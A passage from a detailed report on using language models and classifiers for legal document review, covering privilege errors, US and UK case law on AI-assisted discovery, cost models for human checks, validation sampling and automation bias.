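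GPT-3.5's explanations were a poor guide to whether it was right. It wrote a coherent justification when told that two paragraphs about compensation for uranium miners were deliberative, but it also justified calling the same paragraphs purely factual when told that they were. A lawyer who checks a model's privilege decision by reading its reasons could be persuaded of either answer.

Jason Baron, an expert on the act, labelled four of the five batches of documents alone, so most of the answer key is one expert's opinion. A second lawyer joined him for the other batch, and they discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

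Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested newer models on 4,502 sentences from the same records. They chose Qwen3.5 9B because an agency could run it on its own computers. It did best when the prompt set out the legal test in steps and included five examples that had been misclassified with a simpler prompt.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, an older language model trained on labels | 73.0% | 71.0% | 0.720 | 0.714 |
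| Qwen3.5 9B, best prompt | 54.2% | 80.0% | 0.646 | 0.731 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple prompt | 55.4% | 80.8% | 0.658 | 0.740 |

The newer models found more of the sensitive sentences, but with considerably lower precision. Both are small or inexpensive, so stronger models may do better. Adding a second and third copy of Qwen to check the first did not help, and with the simple prompt it cut recall from 46% to 40%.

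The test also leaves out much of what makes privilege hard to judge. The annotators marked a sentence as deliberative only if it would be so in any context, so by design the sentence alone was enough. Larooij and Graus acknowledge that real reviewers use the rest of the document. Opinions also tend to show in the wording. Among the sentences that all eight versions of their test classified correctly, 85% of the deliberative ones contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we", compared with 35% of the others. The question "are you comfortable with the new dealer terms?" contains no similar sign of whether it is legal or commercial.

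Huffman, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks*, report that language models identify documents covered by attorney-client privilege effectively. Changing the settings that control randomness made little difference, but a method that used the variation between answers improved accuracy significantly. Such a method can reduce a model's random errors but can't reveal whom Tom works for. A model that lacks this fact may give the same wrong answer every time.

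### Why can one mistake cost so much?

A court may accept a review that misses one responsive document in five, but a privilege review with the same recall could give the opponent hundreds of confidential exchanges with lawyers, and even one could do serious damage. In *Starr v. United States*, a lawsuit over the government's takeover of the insurer AIG, the government produced an email exchange with an in-house lawyer. The exchange described the legal basis for the takeover as being on "thin ice".

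Producing a privileged document generally waives the privilege, so the opponent can keep and use it. Before 2008, a careless disclosure could also oblige the party to hand over everything else on the same topic. Federal Rule of Evidence 502 ended that for inadvertent disclosures. Keeling and colleagues warn that an opponent who succeeds in keeping the document may still press for the rest.

Nobody can make the opponent's lawyers forget a privileged document they have read, even if a judge orders them to return it. They may still know which witness to question or which weakness to look for. Oard and Webber cite research on hindsight bias suggesting that people may be unable to think as they did before they saw the information.

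Withholding too much is also a mistake, because it keeps evidence from the other side and fills the privilege log with claims that the opponent can challenge one by one. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-Document Responsiveness Test, Model Price Did Not Predict Accuracy* reports that the vendor Decover recommends lawyers check every document a model marks privileged if the model's precision is below 75%. The models that found the most sensitive material in the White House tests all had precision well below that. But a disclosure is much harder to reverse than an improper privilege claim, which a lawyer can correct by producing the document later. This is a reason to choose which documents people check by how harmful a mistake would be, as Vinjumur does in *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*.

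### How much can a party take back?

Several legal remedies for mistaken disclosure weaken the argument that every document needs a human privilege check. Under Rule 502(b), a party keeps its privilege if it disclosed the material inadvertently, had taken reasonable steps to prevent disclosure, and acted promptly to correct the error. The party claiming privilege has to prove this. EDRM's *Privilege Waived Because Pre-Production Measures Were Not Shown to Be Reasonable* (2026) recounts how Wilson Aerospace failed to do so when it tried to recover 576 documents from Boeing.

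It is hard to predict which precautions a court will consider reasonable. Steptoe's *Check Your Parachute* describes a New York ruling against a company called Arena. Its lawyers had taken some sensible precautions, but they had not read a reasonably large sample of the documents before producing them, although they faced no deadline. The judge held that the precautions must be reasonable "in the aggregate". In the 2008 case *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, a party lost its privilege over 165 documents after its lawyer relied on keyword searches and did not sample the documents that the searches passed as safe.

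The two sides can also sign a clawback agreement, promising to return privileged documents that either produces by mistake. In *Irth Solutions v. Windstream* (2017), a federal court in Ohio found that Windstream had waived its privilege despite such an agreement, because its lawyers had been so careless. An agreement binds only the parties who made it, so a different opponent in another lawsuit could still argue that the privilege was waived.

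An order under Rule 502(d) gives much stronger protection. A judge can order that disclosure in the case doesn't waive privilege there or in any other federal or state proceeding, and can excuse the party from showing that it took reasonable care. In September 2025 such an order allowed Amazon to recover documents from the Federal Trade Commission after Amazon had reviewed them again for privilege. Amazon still had to litigate the point, because the plaintiffs argued that the second review showed it had meant to produce the documents. The judge disagreed, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*.

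A 502(d) order makes it much less risky for a company to let software make most of the privilege decisions. But the order can't undo what the opponent has learned, and the company can ask for a document back only if somebody notices that it was privileged. Suppose the manager's message to Dana was a request for legal advice and Tom was a colleague. If the software classifies it as a business email, a contract lawyer who samples the production will probably do the same. The company may first learn of the mistake when the customers' lawyers show the email to Dana at her deposition.

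## What human review does the law require?

No general rule in US federal courts requires a person to read each document before a company produces or withholds it. However, a lawyer is accountable for the search as a whole, and a regulator or a negotiated order may require more. The law is least settled on how much a company must tell its opponent about its method. Two judges in the same California district reached different results on that point within days of each other in 2026.

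### Who answers for a production?

Federal Civil Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer for the sales manager's company to sign its response to the customers' requests. By signing, she certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the response complies with the rules and has no improper purpose, such as delay. If her certification breaks the rule without substantial justification, the judge must penalise her, the company or both.

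The drafters explained in 1983 that the lawyer's signature doesn't guarantee the truth of the client's answers. She certifies that she made a reasonable effort to ensure that the client provided its responsive documents, and she may rely on what the client and other lawyers tell her where appropriate. She can therefore sign for a review by 225 lawyers, like Verizon's, even if she has seen few of their decisions. If a language model makes the decisions, the inquiry shifts to the design of the prompt, the sampling and the records of the checks, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* (TAR is technology-assisted review). A lawyer who can't explain those choices will have trouble defending her signature.

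Lawyers also have professional duties. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies its model rules of conduct to generative AI. To be competent, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, but they needn't become experts. They must also check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. In an example close to document review, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all, provided she first tested the tool on a smaller group, read those contracts herself and found the summaries accurate.

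Under the opinion, managing lawyers should set clear AI policies, train their staff and make sure that people inside and outside the firm follow the professional rules. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules.

A court can fault a lawyer who lets AI replace his own judgement entirely. In *White v. Walmart*, an employment case in Indiana, the plaintiff's lawyer fed Walmart's discovery responses into an AI program and sent the court the faults it listed. National Law Review's *Indiana Federal Court Finds You Cannot Rely on AI* reports that in April 2026 the judge called this "a perilous shortcut" and held that the lawyer had not met his duty to confer in good faith. The ruling concerned complaints about an opponent's responses, so it doesn't prohibit lawyers from using a model to sort a client's documents while they test the results.

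### Must a person read each document?

In *Da Silva Moore*, the 2012 case in which Judge Peck approved predictive coding, people would still read the documents the classifier selected. The parties mainly disagreed about the details. The defendant wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at about $5 each, but Peck refused to set a number before anyone had seen the results. The plaintiffs also argued that no lawyer using this method could certify the production as complete. Peck replied that Rule 26(g) requires a certificate of completeness only for the information that parties must volunteer without a request. He thought no lawyer could honestly certify that a production from millions of emails was complete, whatever the review method.

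In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck wrote that courts shouldn't hold technology-assisted review to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use the software. Peck thought it would probably work better than the city's keywords but refused to require it, because the responding party can choose its own method if that method is reasonable.

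In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), the court applied similar principles to a language model. An order already in force required each side to disclose any plan to filter out documents with technology-assisted review. LinkedIn disclosed its plan on May 15 and supplied its 25 search strings. When the plaintiffs asked for more, LinkedIn said that it had used no training documents and that the decisions of Relativity's tool would be final, subject to checks on samples.

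The plaintiffs never objected to the tool making final responsiveness decisions. They objected to the keyword filter and asked for error figures, and Judge Laurel Beeler ruled against them on both. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls the ruling the first by a federal court to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. The judge accepted it only in the sense that she saw the arrangement and let it continue. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that she did not rule on that question, because nobody had raised it.

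For years, classifiers had already been making the final decision on documents below the cut-off. LinkedIn's tool also made the final decision on which documents were responsive, whereas in earlier reviews people had usually confirmed those decisions.

Beeler's reasoning on keywords depended on the plaintiffs' failure to identify a search string that was too narrow. They argued that filtering would artificially shrink the document set before the tool reviewed it, and she wrote that this concern "might be warranted" if they had identified such a string. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her order that the two sides discuss the strings, which allowed them to return to court if they couldn't agree. She therefore accepted keyword filtering before language-model review as a reasonable sequence without deciding whether these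 25 strings were good enough.

One of the cases she cited shows how many responsive documents can be lost even when the order of search methods is reasonable. In *In re Biomet*, a 2013 dispute over hip implants, keywords had cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before predictive coding began. Sampling indicated that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the rejected documents were responsive, compared with 1.37% to 2.47% of the original collection. At the midpoints of these ranges, the keywords had removed about 147,000 of some 374,000 responsive documents, or nearly 40%. The judge still refused to make Biomet start again, because testing whether a different order would find more responsive documents might have cost the company millions of dollars.

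*Schulte* doesn't bind other judges. It leaves open what would happen if a party challenged a model's final decisions directly, for example with evidence that the model had missed a group of important emails. By early December 2026, no later federal ruling appeared to have addressed that question, though courts had meanwhile issued several decisions and agreed orders about disclosure.

### What must a company tell its opponent?

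The *Schulte* plaintiffs wanted elusion estimates, the tool's error rate and the number of people checking its work. Beeler treated the request as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched, which courts disfavour unless the requesting party points to a specific deficiency in the production. The plaintiffs pointed only to the number of documents the tool would review, 204,444, and she found that insufficient.

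Her test is hard to meet, because only LinkedIn has the data needed to calculate elusion. The plaintiffs have to look for other signs of a gap, such as a missing custodian or an email thread that breaks off. In the price-fixing case, the customers' lawyers would have little more than suspicion unless the competitor's files contained a note such as "called him at 10.10, he'll confirm by email". They could use that note to show that the email ought to exist and that the company hadn't produced it.

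On July 2, another judge in the same district, Thomas Hixson, took a less restrictive approach in *FTC v. Uber*. Uber's reviewers, who were training a classifier, had marked only about 10% of documents responsive, and the Federal Trade Commission suspected them of reading its requests too narrowly. Uber blamed broad search terms. Hixson saw "no real way to answer that question without data", so he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked not responsive in the first training set. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that he also refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because its production was due in 11 days.

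Uber objected that the training documents were work product because they would reveal its lawyers' thinking. Hixson replied that the same argument would also protect the responsive documents, so no review could ever lead to a production.

The two rulings are barely compatible. In *Schulte*, an order specified what each party had to disclose, and LinkedIn had complied. Hixson was responding to a dispute over how people had applied the requests, which the sample could help resolve. But the FTC's evidence of a problem was also little more than a number. Berman and colleagues expect courts to keep disagreeing about disclosure where the parties haven't settled it.

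Parties who do settle it have reached very different terms. In *James v. Cerebras*, a judge approved an agreed protocol on July 7 that requires each side to disclose every prompt it uses and send the other side any change within three business days. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), each side must also list the document types its model can't handle, explain how it will review those instead, and aim for an elusion rate of no more than 3%. That limit may offer little protection, because if 2% of the documents in a set are responsive, a tool that discarded everything would have an elusion rate of 2% and pass.

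In *Air-Evac v. Aetna*, by contrast, the parties agreed in November 2026 to treat prompts, outputs and logs as protected work product. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) stresses that the judge approved an agreement and did not decide a dispute. It is still unclear whether a court would force an unwilling party to reveal its review prompts. Lawyers can usually withhold a written review protocol, and a prompt serves much the same purpose, which is a strong argument for protecting prompts too.

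Expert witnesses fall under separate rules, which require a party to disclose the facts and data its expert considered. Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026) describes a Connecticut judge who ordered production of an expert's prompts and a Nevada judge who protected an expert's prompts but ordered production of case summaries the AI had written. In a later case, a district judge held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents were part of the basis for her opinions. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. Lawyers who use a model to select documents for an expert would be wise to save every version of the prompt.

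### Can a regulator forbid human review?

The Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice restricts some human review in merger investigations. In these investigations, it can issue a second request, a broad demand for documents like the one Verizon received. Its model agreement for companies that want to answer with predictive coding bars them from using people or search terms to remove documents that the classifier has marked responsive, unless the division consents in writing. People may still check those documents for privilege.

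The same agreement rules out the keyword filtering that Beeler allowed. It requires lawyers experienced in the issues to train the classifier, and the company must name those lawyers. After training, the company draws five random samples from the documents classed as not responsive, and the division's staff choose one or two of the samples to read.

The agreement gives no reason for banning a second relevance review. The most likely reason is that reviewers discard responsive documents along with irrelevant ones, and the division could not easily tell. Project A's reviewers discarded responsive documents, but they also removed far more irrelevant ones. Under these terms, those irrelevant documents would have gone to the government unless they were privileged. A company may reasonably worry about giving a regulator that much unrelated material, especially if some of it concerns other possible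 violations.

It is uncertain whether the division still insists on the ban. The agreement is undated, sets no precedent and leaves the division free to set different terms in later investigations. An undated article by a consultancy, Law360's *How Generative AI May Aid Merger Clearance Process*, describes "training a model and producing everything" as the current practice. The Department of Justice's *Model Second Request* (2025) requires a complete search unless the department agrees in writing to a change. KPMG notes that an earlier version required companies to describe their search methods in writing before using any software. It would therefore be wise for a company to ask the division before having people review the classifier's selection.

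In criminal and other enforcement investigations, prosecutors often ask for details of the review method. According to Mondaq, they sometimes insist that companies use generative AI before narrowing the set of documents with search terms. Companies have less protection in these investigations than in a lawsuit, where they can negotiate a review protocol and take disputes about it to a judge.

### England and Ireland

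Ireland's High Court approved the use of predictive coding in *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* in 2015, over the other side's objection, on condition that the process was transparent enough. In 2016 the English High Court approved its use in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*, where both sides had agreed to it. In England's Business and Property Courts, which hear most large commercial cases, parties with more than 50,000 documents to review must now explain why if they choose not to use such software.

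In England and Ireland, responsibility falls more directly on the client than in the United States. An English party signs a certificate that it has carried out its disclosure duties, and an Irish party swears an affidavit listing its documents.

Neither country appears to have a decision like *Schulte*. The nearest is *Gormsen v. Meta*, in which the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal had no general objection to AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle such a complex case. Whittaker's *AI-Assisted Disclosure* suggests that the reasoning in *Schulte* may still appeal to English practitioners.

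### Do the rules deal with missing context?

Compliance with the US rules depends mostly on the review process and its sampled results, so the company could comply fully and still fail to produce the sales manager's "sure — let's do it!" email. Its lawyers could test the prompt, as Formal Opinion 512 recommends, and read samples of the discarded documents without recognising what the email meant. One of them could then properly sign the response.

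Her position changes if she learns about the telephone call. Rule 26(g) refers to the best of the signer's knowledge, so a lawyer who has heard about the proposal from the manager, and knows how he answered, can't honestly leave the email out because a model discarded it. It is less clear whether a reasonable inquiry requires her to ask him. American lawyers routinely interview custodians, and in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2004) a federal judge in New York told lawyers to speak with the "key players" in a dispute in order to find and preserve those people's records. None of the decisions on predictive coding or language models requires lawyers to ask witnesses what their ambiguous messages meant.

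Relativity's tool might prompt such a conversation, because it lists the assumptions behind each decision and any additional facts that could reverse its prediction. Berman and colleagues include these notes among the outputs whose disclosure courts have not yet considered. A note that the email's meaning depends on an unseen proposal could lead a lawyer to call the manager, but a model might produce the same note for thousands of other short replies.

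Hixson and the Antitrust Division's agreement both require showing discarded documents to the other side, which brings in readers who know different facts. An investigator who had interviewed the competitor might see at once that the manager's email was relevant. But if the company had discarded 100,000 documents and disclosed a random sample of 300, the sample would have only a 0.3% chance of including the email.

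In England's Business and Property Courts, a party must disclose any unprivileged document it is actually aware of that damages its own case, even if no search finds it. A company counts as aware if anyone with responsibility for the events in dispute is aware, and it must take reasonable steps to check with such people who have since left. If the sales manager was responsible for prices and remembers his reply, the company must disclose it, whatever score the software gave it. In practice, somebody has to ask him, and a truthful answer could expose him to prosecution.

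## Which forms of human review are worth their cost?

US law generally requires a company's search to be reasonable as a whole, so its lawyers can usually decide how much people read. They can pay people to read everything, check what the software selects, sample what it discards, or judge the documents it classifies with low confidence. They can also use reviewers' time to find facts that no document records and write them down for the software. These methods catch different errors, and some cost far more per error caught than others.

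### What review costs in 2026

*Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey widens the gap between on-site and remote review answers* (Robinson, 2026) reports 47 responses from the industry, nearly half of them from law firms. For on-site reviewers, 34% of responses put the price at $25 to $40 an hour and 49% put it above $40. For remote reviewers, 51% put it at $25 to $40 and 30% put it above $40. These figures are estimates of going rates, and Robinson works for a company that sells review services.

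At $25 to $40 an hour, human review costs 50 to 80 cents a document if reviewers work at the industry average of 50 documents an hour. At the 20 to 25 documents an hour seen in research exercises, it costs $1 to $2.

Language-model review seems to be cheaper than review by on-site lawyers. Robinson's companion article, *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts GenAI review answers in lower per-document bands*, compares the 23 survey responses that gave a per-document price for both. In 18, the model was in a lower price band, and in none was it clearly in a higher one. ComplexDiscovery (2026) describes 11 to 50 cents a document as an emerging competitive range, based on the survey's previous edition, which had 53 responses.

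At $40 an hour, the 1,123 hours reviewers spent in the opioid test would cost about $45,000. Running a model over the same 45,004 documents would cost between $5,000 and $22,500. Robinson warns that the full cost of using a model can also include human quality checks and handling files the software cannot process.

### When is one check worth paying for?

Let p be the chance that the software's decision on a document is wrong, and L the loss if the mistake stands. A check costs c, and the checker has a chance r of correcting a mistake. On average the check saves p × r × L, so it is worth paying for when

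p > c / (rL)

Suppose a human check costs $1 and corrects 80% of mistakes. If a mistake would cost $5,000, checking pays when the chance of a mistake is above 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. If a mistake would cost $2, the chance has to be above 62.5%, and software that was wrong that often would need replacing.

The rule assumes that a checker never spoils a correct decision. If she does so with probability w, at a loss of L′ each time, the check is worth

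p × r × L − (1 − p) × w × L′ − c

In Project A, the reviewers read 1,602 sampled documents, correctly removed 161 and wrongly removed 57. If review costs $1 a document, and wrongly removing a document costs as much as wrongly leaving one in, the check saves money only if each mistake costs more than $15.40 (1,602 / (161 − 57)). Releasing a trade secret easily costs that much, unlike releasing a harmless document such as a canteen notice.

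### What each use of time can catch

| Use of time | Errors it can catch | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | Any error that the text reveals | Readers' own slips, and errors due to facts they don't know |
| Checking what the software selects | Irrelevant or privileged documents about to go out | Everything the software discarded |
| Sampling what it discards | Faults that affect many documents | Most rare errors |
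| Judging unsure or disputed documents | Borderline cases, failed files and errors that only one tool makes | Confident errors that the tools share |
| Finding and recording missing facts | Errors due to outside context | Slips, and facts that nobody reveals |

Reading everything covers both piles, but first-level reviewers still missed between a third and a half of the responsive documents in the two direct comparisons with language models. A second reading by similar people may not help much. Harbison and colleagues question whether a separate quality-control reviewer adds much when reviewers already work in pairs, because solicitors disagreed with the barristers they checked about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. A second reader is more useful if she has information the first reader lacked.

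Reviewing a sample corrects few documents directly, but it is worth the cost when it exposes a fault that the lawyers can fix across the whole collection. Suppose a badly worded instruction makes a model discard 3,000 responsive documents out of 100,000. A random sample of 500 would contain about 15 of them, enough for a lawyer to notice the pattern and rewrite the instruction. If her time costs $5 a document, the sample costs $2,500, or 83 cents for each of the 3,000 documents it helps recover, plus the price of running the model again. Paying people $1 a document to read all 100,000 would cost $33 per recovered document, even if they made no mistakes.

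### Why a second look at the text doesn't help with a missing fact

Imagine a group of emails with the same text, some relevant and some not, depending on unrecorded conversations. The software discards them all. A checker who has only the text can't distinguish the wrong decisions from the right ones, so if she overturns a share q of them, she overturns the same share of each. Both r and w then equal q, and her check is worth

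q × [pL − (1 − p)L′] − c

If the part in brackets is negative, her changes do more harm than good. If it is positive, the company would do better to reverse the software's decision on the whole group without paying anyone to read it. So her check is never worth paying for, however large the loss. This holds only for errors caused by a missing fact. An attentive checker can still help when the text contains enough information and the software has misread it.

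The software's confidence scores won't identify these emails either. Suppose two of 10,000 short replies like "sure — let's do it!" accept an illegal proposal. A well-calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right, would give each reply a 99.98% probability of being irrelevant. That figure is correct for the group. The competitor's telephone call makes one reply relevant without changing its text, so the model gives that reply the same probability as the others.

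Each reply has a 0.02% chance of error, just below the 0.025% threshold for checking when a mistake would lose $5,000, so even a rule designed to catch expensive mistakes would leave the replies unchecked. Lowering the threshold would send all 10,000 to a checker who couldn't identify the two wrong ones.

### Sending people only the doubtful documents

*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) describes a system that applies the cost rule to each document separately. One classifier estimates the chance that a document is responsive, and another estimates the chance that it is privileged. The software then produces the document, lists it as privileged or discards it, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Junior reviewers check responsiveness only where the expected saving exceeds the cost of their time, and senior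 reviewers then do the same for privilege.

Two lawyers and a technical specialist each supplied costs, with a real case in mind:

| Cost per document | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking responsiveness | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Checking privilege | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Producing a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Producing an irrelevant document | $5 | $0.03 | $0.10 |
| Listing as privileged a document the other side should get | $150 | $10 | $1 |
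| Listing an irrelevant document as privileged | $3 | $2 | $1 |
| Discarding a responsive document | $15 | $8 | $1 |

Suppose a document has a 90% chance of being responsive and, independently, a 5% chance of being privileged. At Case 1's costs, producing it has an expected cost of $27.50, nearly all from the small risk of disclosing privileged advice. Discarding it costs $13.50 on average, and listing it as privileged costs far more, so the software alone would discard a document that the other side should probably receive. A senior lawyer's privilege check costs $5 and reduces the expected cost by $13, to about 50 cents, so the system assigns one. A junior check on responsiveness would save nothing, because the software would discard the document either way.

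Oard and colleagues had no public document set with labels for both responsiveness and privilege, so they used 199,328 Reuters news stories. In each of 120 runs, one news topic stood in for responsive documents and another for privileged ones.

| Median total cost | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | $248,000 | $248,000 | $248,000 |
| Software alone | $94,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
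| Software with selected checks | $73,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |

In Case 1, the system never sent more than 9.5% of the documents for a responsiveness check or 4% for a privilege check. Reading everything was by far the most expensive option, even though the model's assumption that reviewers make no mistakes favoured it.

In Case 3 the system sent no documents to human review, even though disclosing a privileged document would cost $1,000, because discarding a document costs at most $1, the same as the cheapest check. With 3% to 7% of the stories responsive, discarding everything would have cost roughly $6,000 to $14,000, so the $10,000 result is about what it would cost to produce almost nothing. These are the producing party's costs, and the other side would value the lost evidence differently. A company that set its cost for discarding a document this low could follow the rule exactly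 and still fail to make a reasonable search.

The method also needs reliable probabilities. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?* (Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, 2017) lists among its assumptions that machines can accurately estimate how likely they are to be correct, but language models often can't. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model's probabilities with human relevance judgements on four standard search collections and found that the two were far from matching. When the model gave a document an even chance of being relevant, the true chance was often different.

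Their method first sends people the documents for which the model's two most likely answers are closest in probability. It uses the human decisions to correct the model's probabilities, uses the corrected probabilities to choose the next documents, and repeats this until the budget runs out. The corrected model labels the rest. Takehi and colleagues report that this beat the alternatives at almost every budget. They measured success by whether the labels ranked search engines in the right order, so the size of the benefit in a lawsuit is unknown. The correction also relies on the human judges being right, and judges who don't know about the telephone call would reinforce the model's unjustified confidence.

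For ordinary errors, though, routing can be very cheap. In the subpoena case, the tool was unsure about, or failed to process, 384 documents, and 78 of them were responsive. At $1 a document, reading them would cost about $4.90 for each responsive document found. The 600 documents that the tool firmly rejected contained only ten responsive ones, so reading those would cost $60 for each one found.

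A company can also run two tools and have people judge the documents where the tools disagree. A classifier and a language model make different mistakes, so this should find some mistakes that neither tool flags as doubtful. It can't find a mistake that both tools make because they lack the attachment or any information about the call.

### Do reviewers defer to the software?

Human review corrects few mistakes if the reviewer tends to accept whatever the software suggests. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. It can make people follow wrong advice and overlook problems the software didn't flag.

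The opioid test provides some evidence from legal review. After seeing the tool's reasons, the expert moved towards its answer on only 16 of the 151 documents he reread. But he had already made his own decisions, and a reviewer who sees the tool's answers first might defer more. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision and may make reviewers rely on it too much.

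The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment that is closer to a first-level reviewer's work, though the labelling task was different. The 2,784 participants worked with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, some of them wrong. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Review software could easily create the same problem by letting a reviewer accept a decision with one click but requiring a written reason to overturn it.

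Results for professionals are less worrying. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and studies that found some bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much less of it. Contract reviewers fall somewhere in between because they are trained lawyers but spend about a minute on each document and have little stake in the case.

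*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on how to reduce over-reliance on machine answers. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. A quotation from a ten-page contract may therefore help a reviewer because she can look up the passage, but she can't check an argument about what "sure — let's do it!" probably meant in the same way.

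When checkers defer to the machine, its error rate must be higher for a check to be worth its cost. If deference halves the chance of correcting a mistake, from 0.8 to 0.4, the required error rate for a $5,000 loss rises only to 0.05%. For a $2 loss it rises to 125%, so a check would cost more than it saves even if every machine judgement were wrong.

### How large a validation sample?

Lawyers need an estimate of the software's error rate before they can apply the rule, and the best source is a random sample that an expert judges blind. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend one sample from everything the review covered, not only from the discards. The sample should exclude documents used to train or adjust the software, and the expert should record every decision she changes after reading the documents blind.

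For recall, the usual formula gives the number of responsive documents the sample must contain:

n = 1.96² × R × (1 − R) / e²

When lawyers have no idea of the recall, they assume it is 50%. Estimating it to within five percentage points at 95% confidence then requires a sample with 385 responsive documents. Ahmadia and colleagues say lawyers commonly mistake 385 for the size of the whole sample. If 5% of the set is responsive, the expert has to read about 385 / 0.05 = 7,700 documents, which takes 154 hours at 50 documents an hour.

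Lawyers who expect recall of about 80% need 246 responsive documents to estimate it within five points, which means sampling 4,920 documents in all. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 responsive documents and give a margin of 11 points. At $5 a document, narrowing the margin to five points costs another $19,600. That may be worthwhile if the company expects a fight over whether recall was 75% or 85%, but the money would often be better spent fixing the errors found in the first 1,000 documents.

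Readers who know they are looking at a validation sample may be too strict, as in the Irish elusion tests. Lawyers can reduce this risk by mixing the sample into ordinary batches, so readers can't tell which documents count towards the score. Lawyers should also test again if they change the prompt, the vendor changes the model, or they add many new documents.

### Paying for missing facts

Lawyers can make outside-context errors easier to find by starting from events instead of documents. Suppose telephone records show 12 calls between the sales manager and competitors, and he sent 60 emails in the hour after one or another of them. A lawyer could print those emails and ask him about them. If preparation and the interview cost $1,500, that is $25 an email. She might get a true explanation only half the time, because he may have forgotten or may lie. With a $5,000 loss, the exercise pays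 if more than 1% of the emails conceal something relevant:

25 / (0.5 × 5,000) = 1%

A rate of 1% seems easy to reach among emails he sent just after talking to a competitor. The same interview about 60 random emails would probably waste money.

One answer can also correct many decisions, as when the manager explains what "the golf weekend" meant. If the lawyers learn this before the review, it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. If they learn it afterwards, they have to run the model again, but they can limit the second run to documents the answer might affect. Rerunning the model on 3,000 emails would cost $330 to $1,500 at the survey's prices.

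During the review, lawyers could list the messages that mention an unrecorded conversation and ask each witness about them in a single session. They should also record in the prompt who supplied each fact. Writing "the manager says the call was about lunch" instead of "the call was about lunch" leaves the model able to flag contrary evidence.

### The case for letting software go first

AlixPartners, a consultancy that sells such reviews, argues in a Mondaq article that software should make the first pass and senior lawyers should concentrate on writing the instructions, deciding when to challenge the results, and settling in advance what happens when the software and a reviewer disagree. If a new issue came up, they could rerun the software on that issue instead of starting a second full review.

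If first-level reviewers had made the final decisions in the opioid test, the language model's recall would have fallen to 59.5%, and the company would have paid people to remove evidence that it had a duty to produce. A classifier can be cheap to use on a large collection because, as Cormack and Grossman point out, the cost of labelling 2,000 training documents doesn't depend on the collection's size. It would be the same for the 1.4 million documents in the archive from which the test set came.

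Using a language model for routine reading would also free money for a senior lawyer's time. Having lawyers read 100,000 documents at 80 cents per document costs $80,000, while a language model costs $11,000 to $50,000. The $30,000 to $69,000 saved would pay for 60 to 138 hours of a senior lawyer's time at $500 an hour. The senior lawyer could interview witnesses and read the most important documents, and so find errors that a first-level reviewer would be no more likely than the software to notice.

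The AlixPartners article acknowledges that software also spreads mistakes faster. A wrong summary can become part of the theory of the case and seem settled because everyone repeats it.

### The case for reading more

The cost rule works only if lawyers can estimate the chance and cost of a mistake, and they can't do that well for the rare document that decides a case. A validation sample will almost certainly not include it. A faulty prompt can cause a model to miss every document of a certain kind, while 24 reviewers with different habits are less likely to miss them all. People reading for one purpose also notice other things, such as a custodian whose emails stop in March or a nickname nobody has explained. This helps them question witnesses later, but the cost models leave out this benefit.

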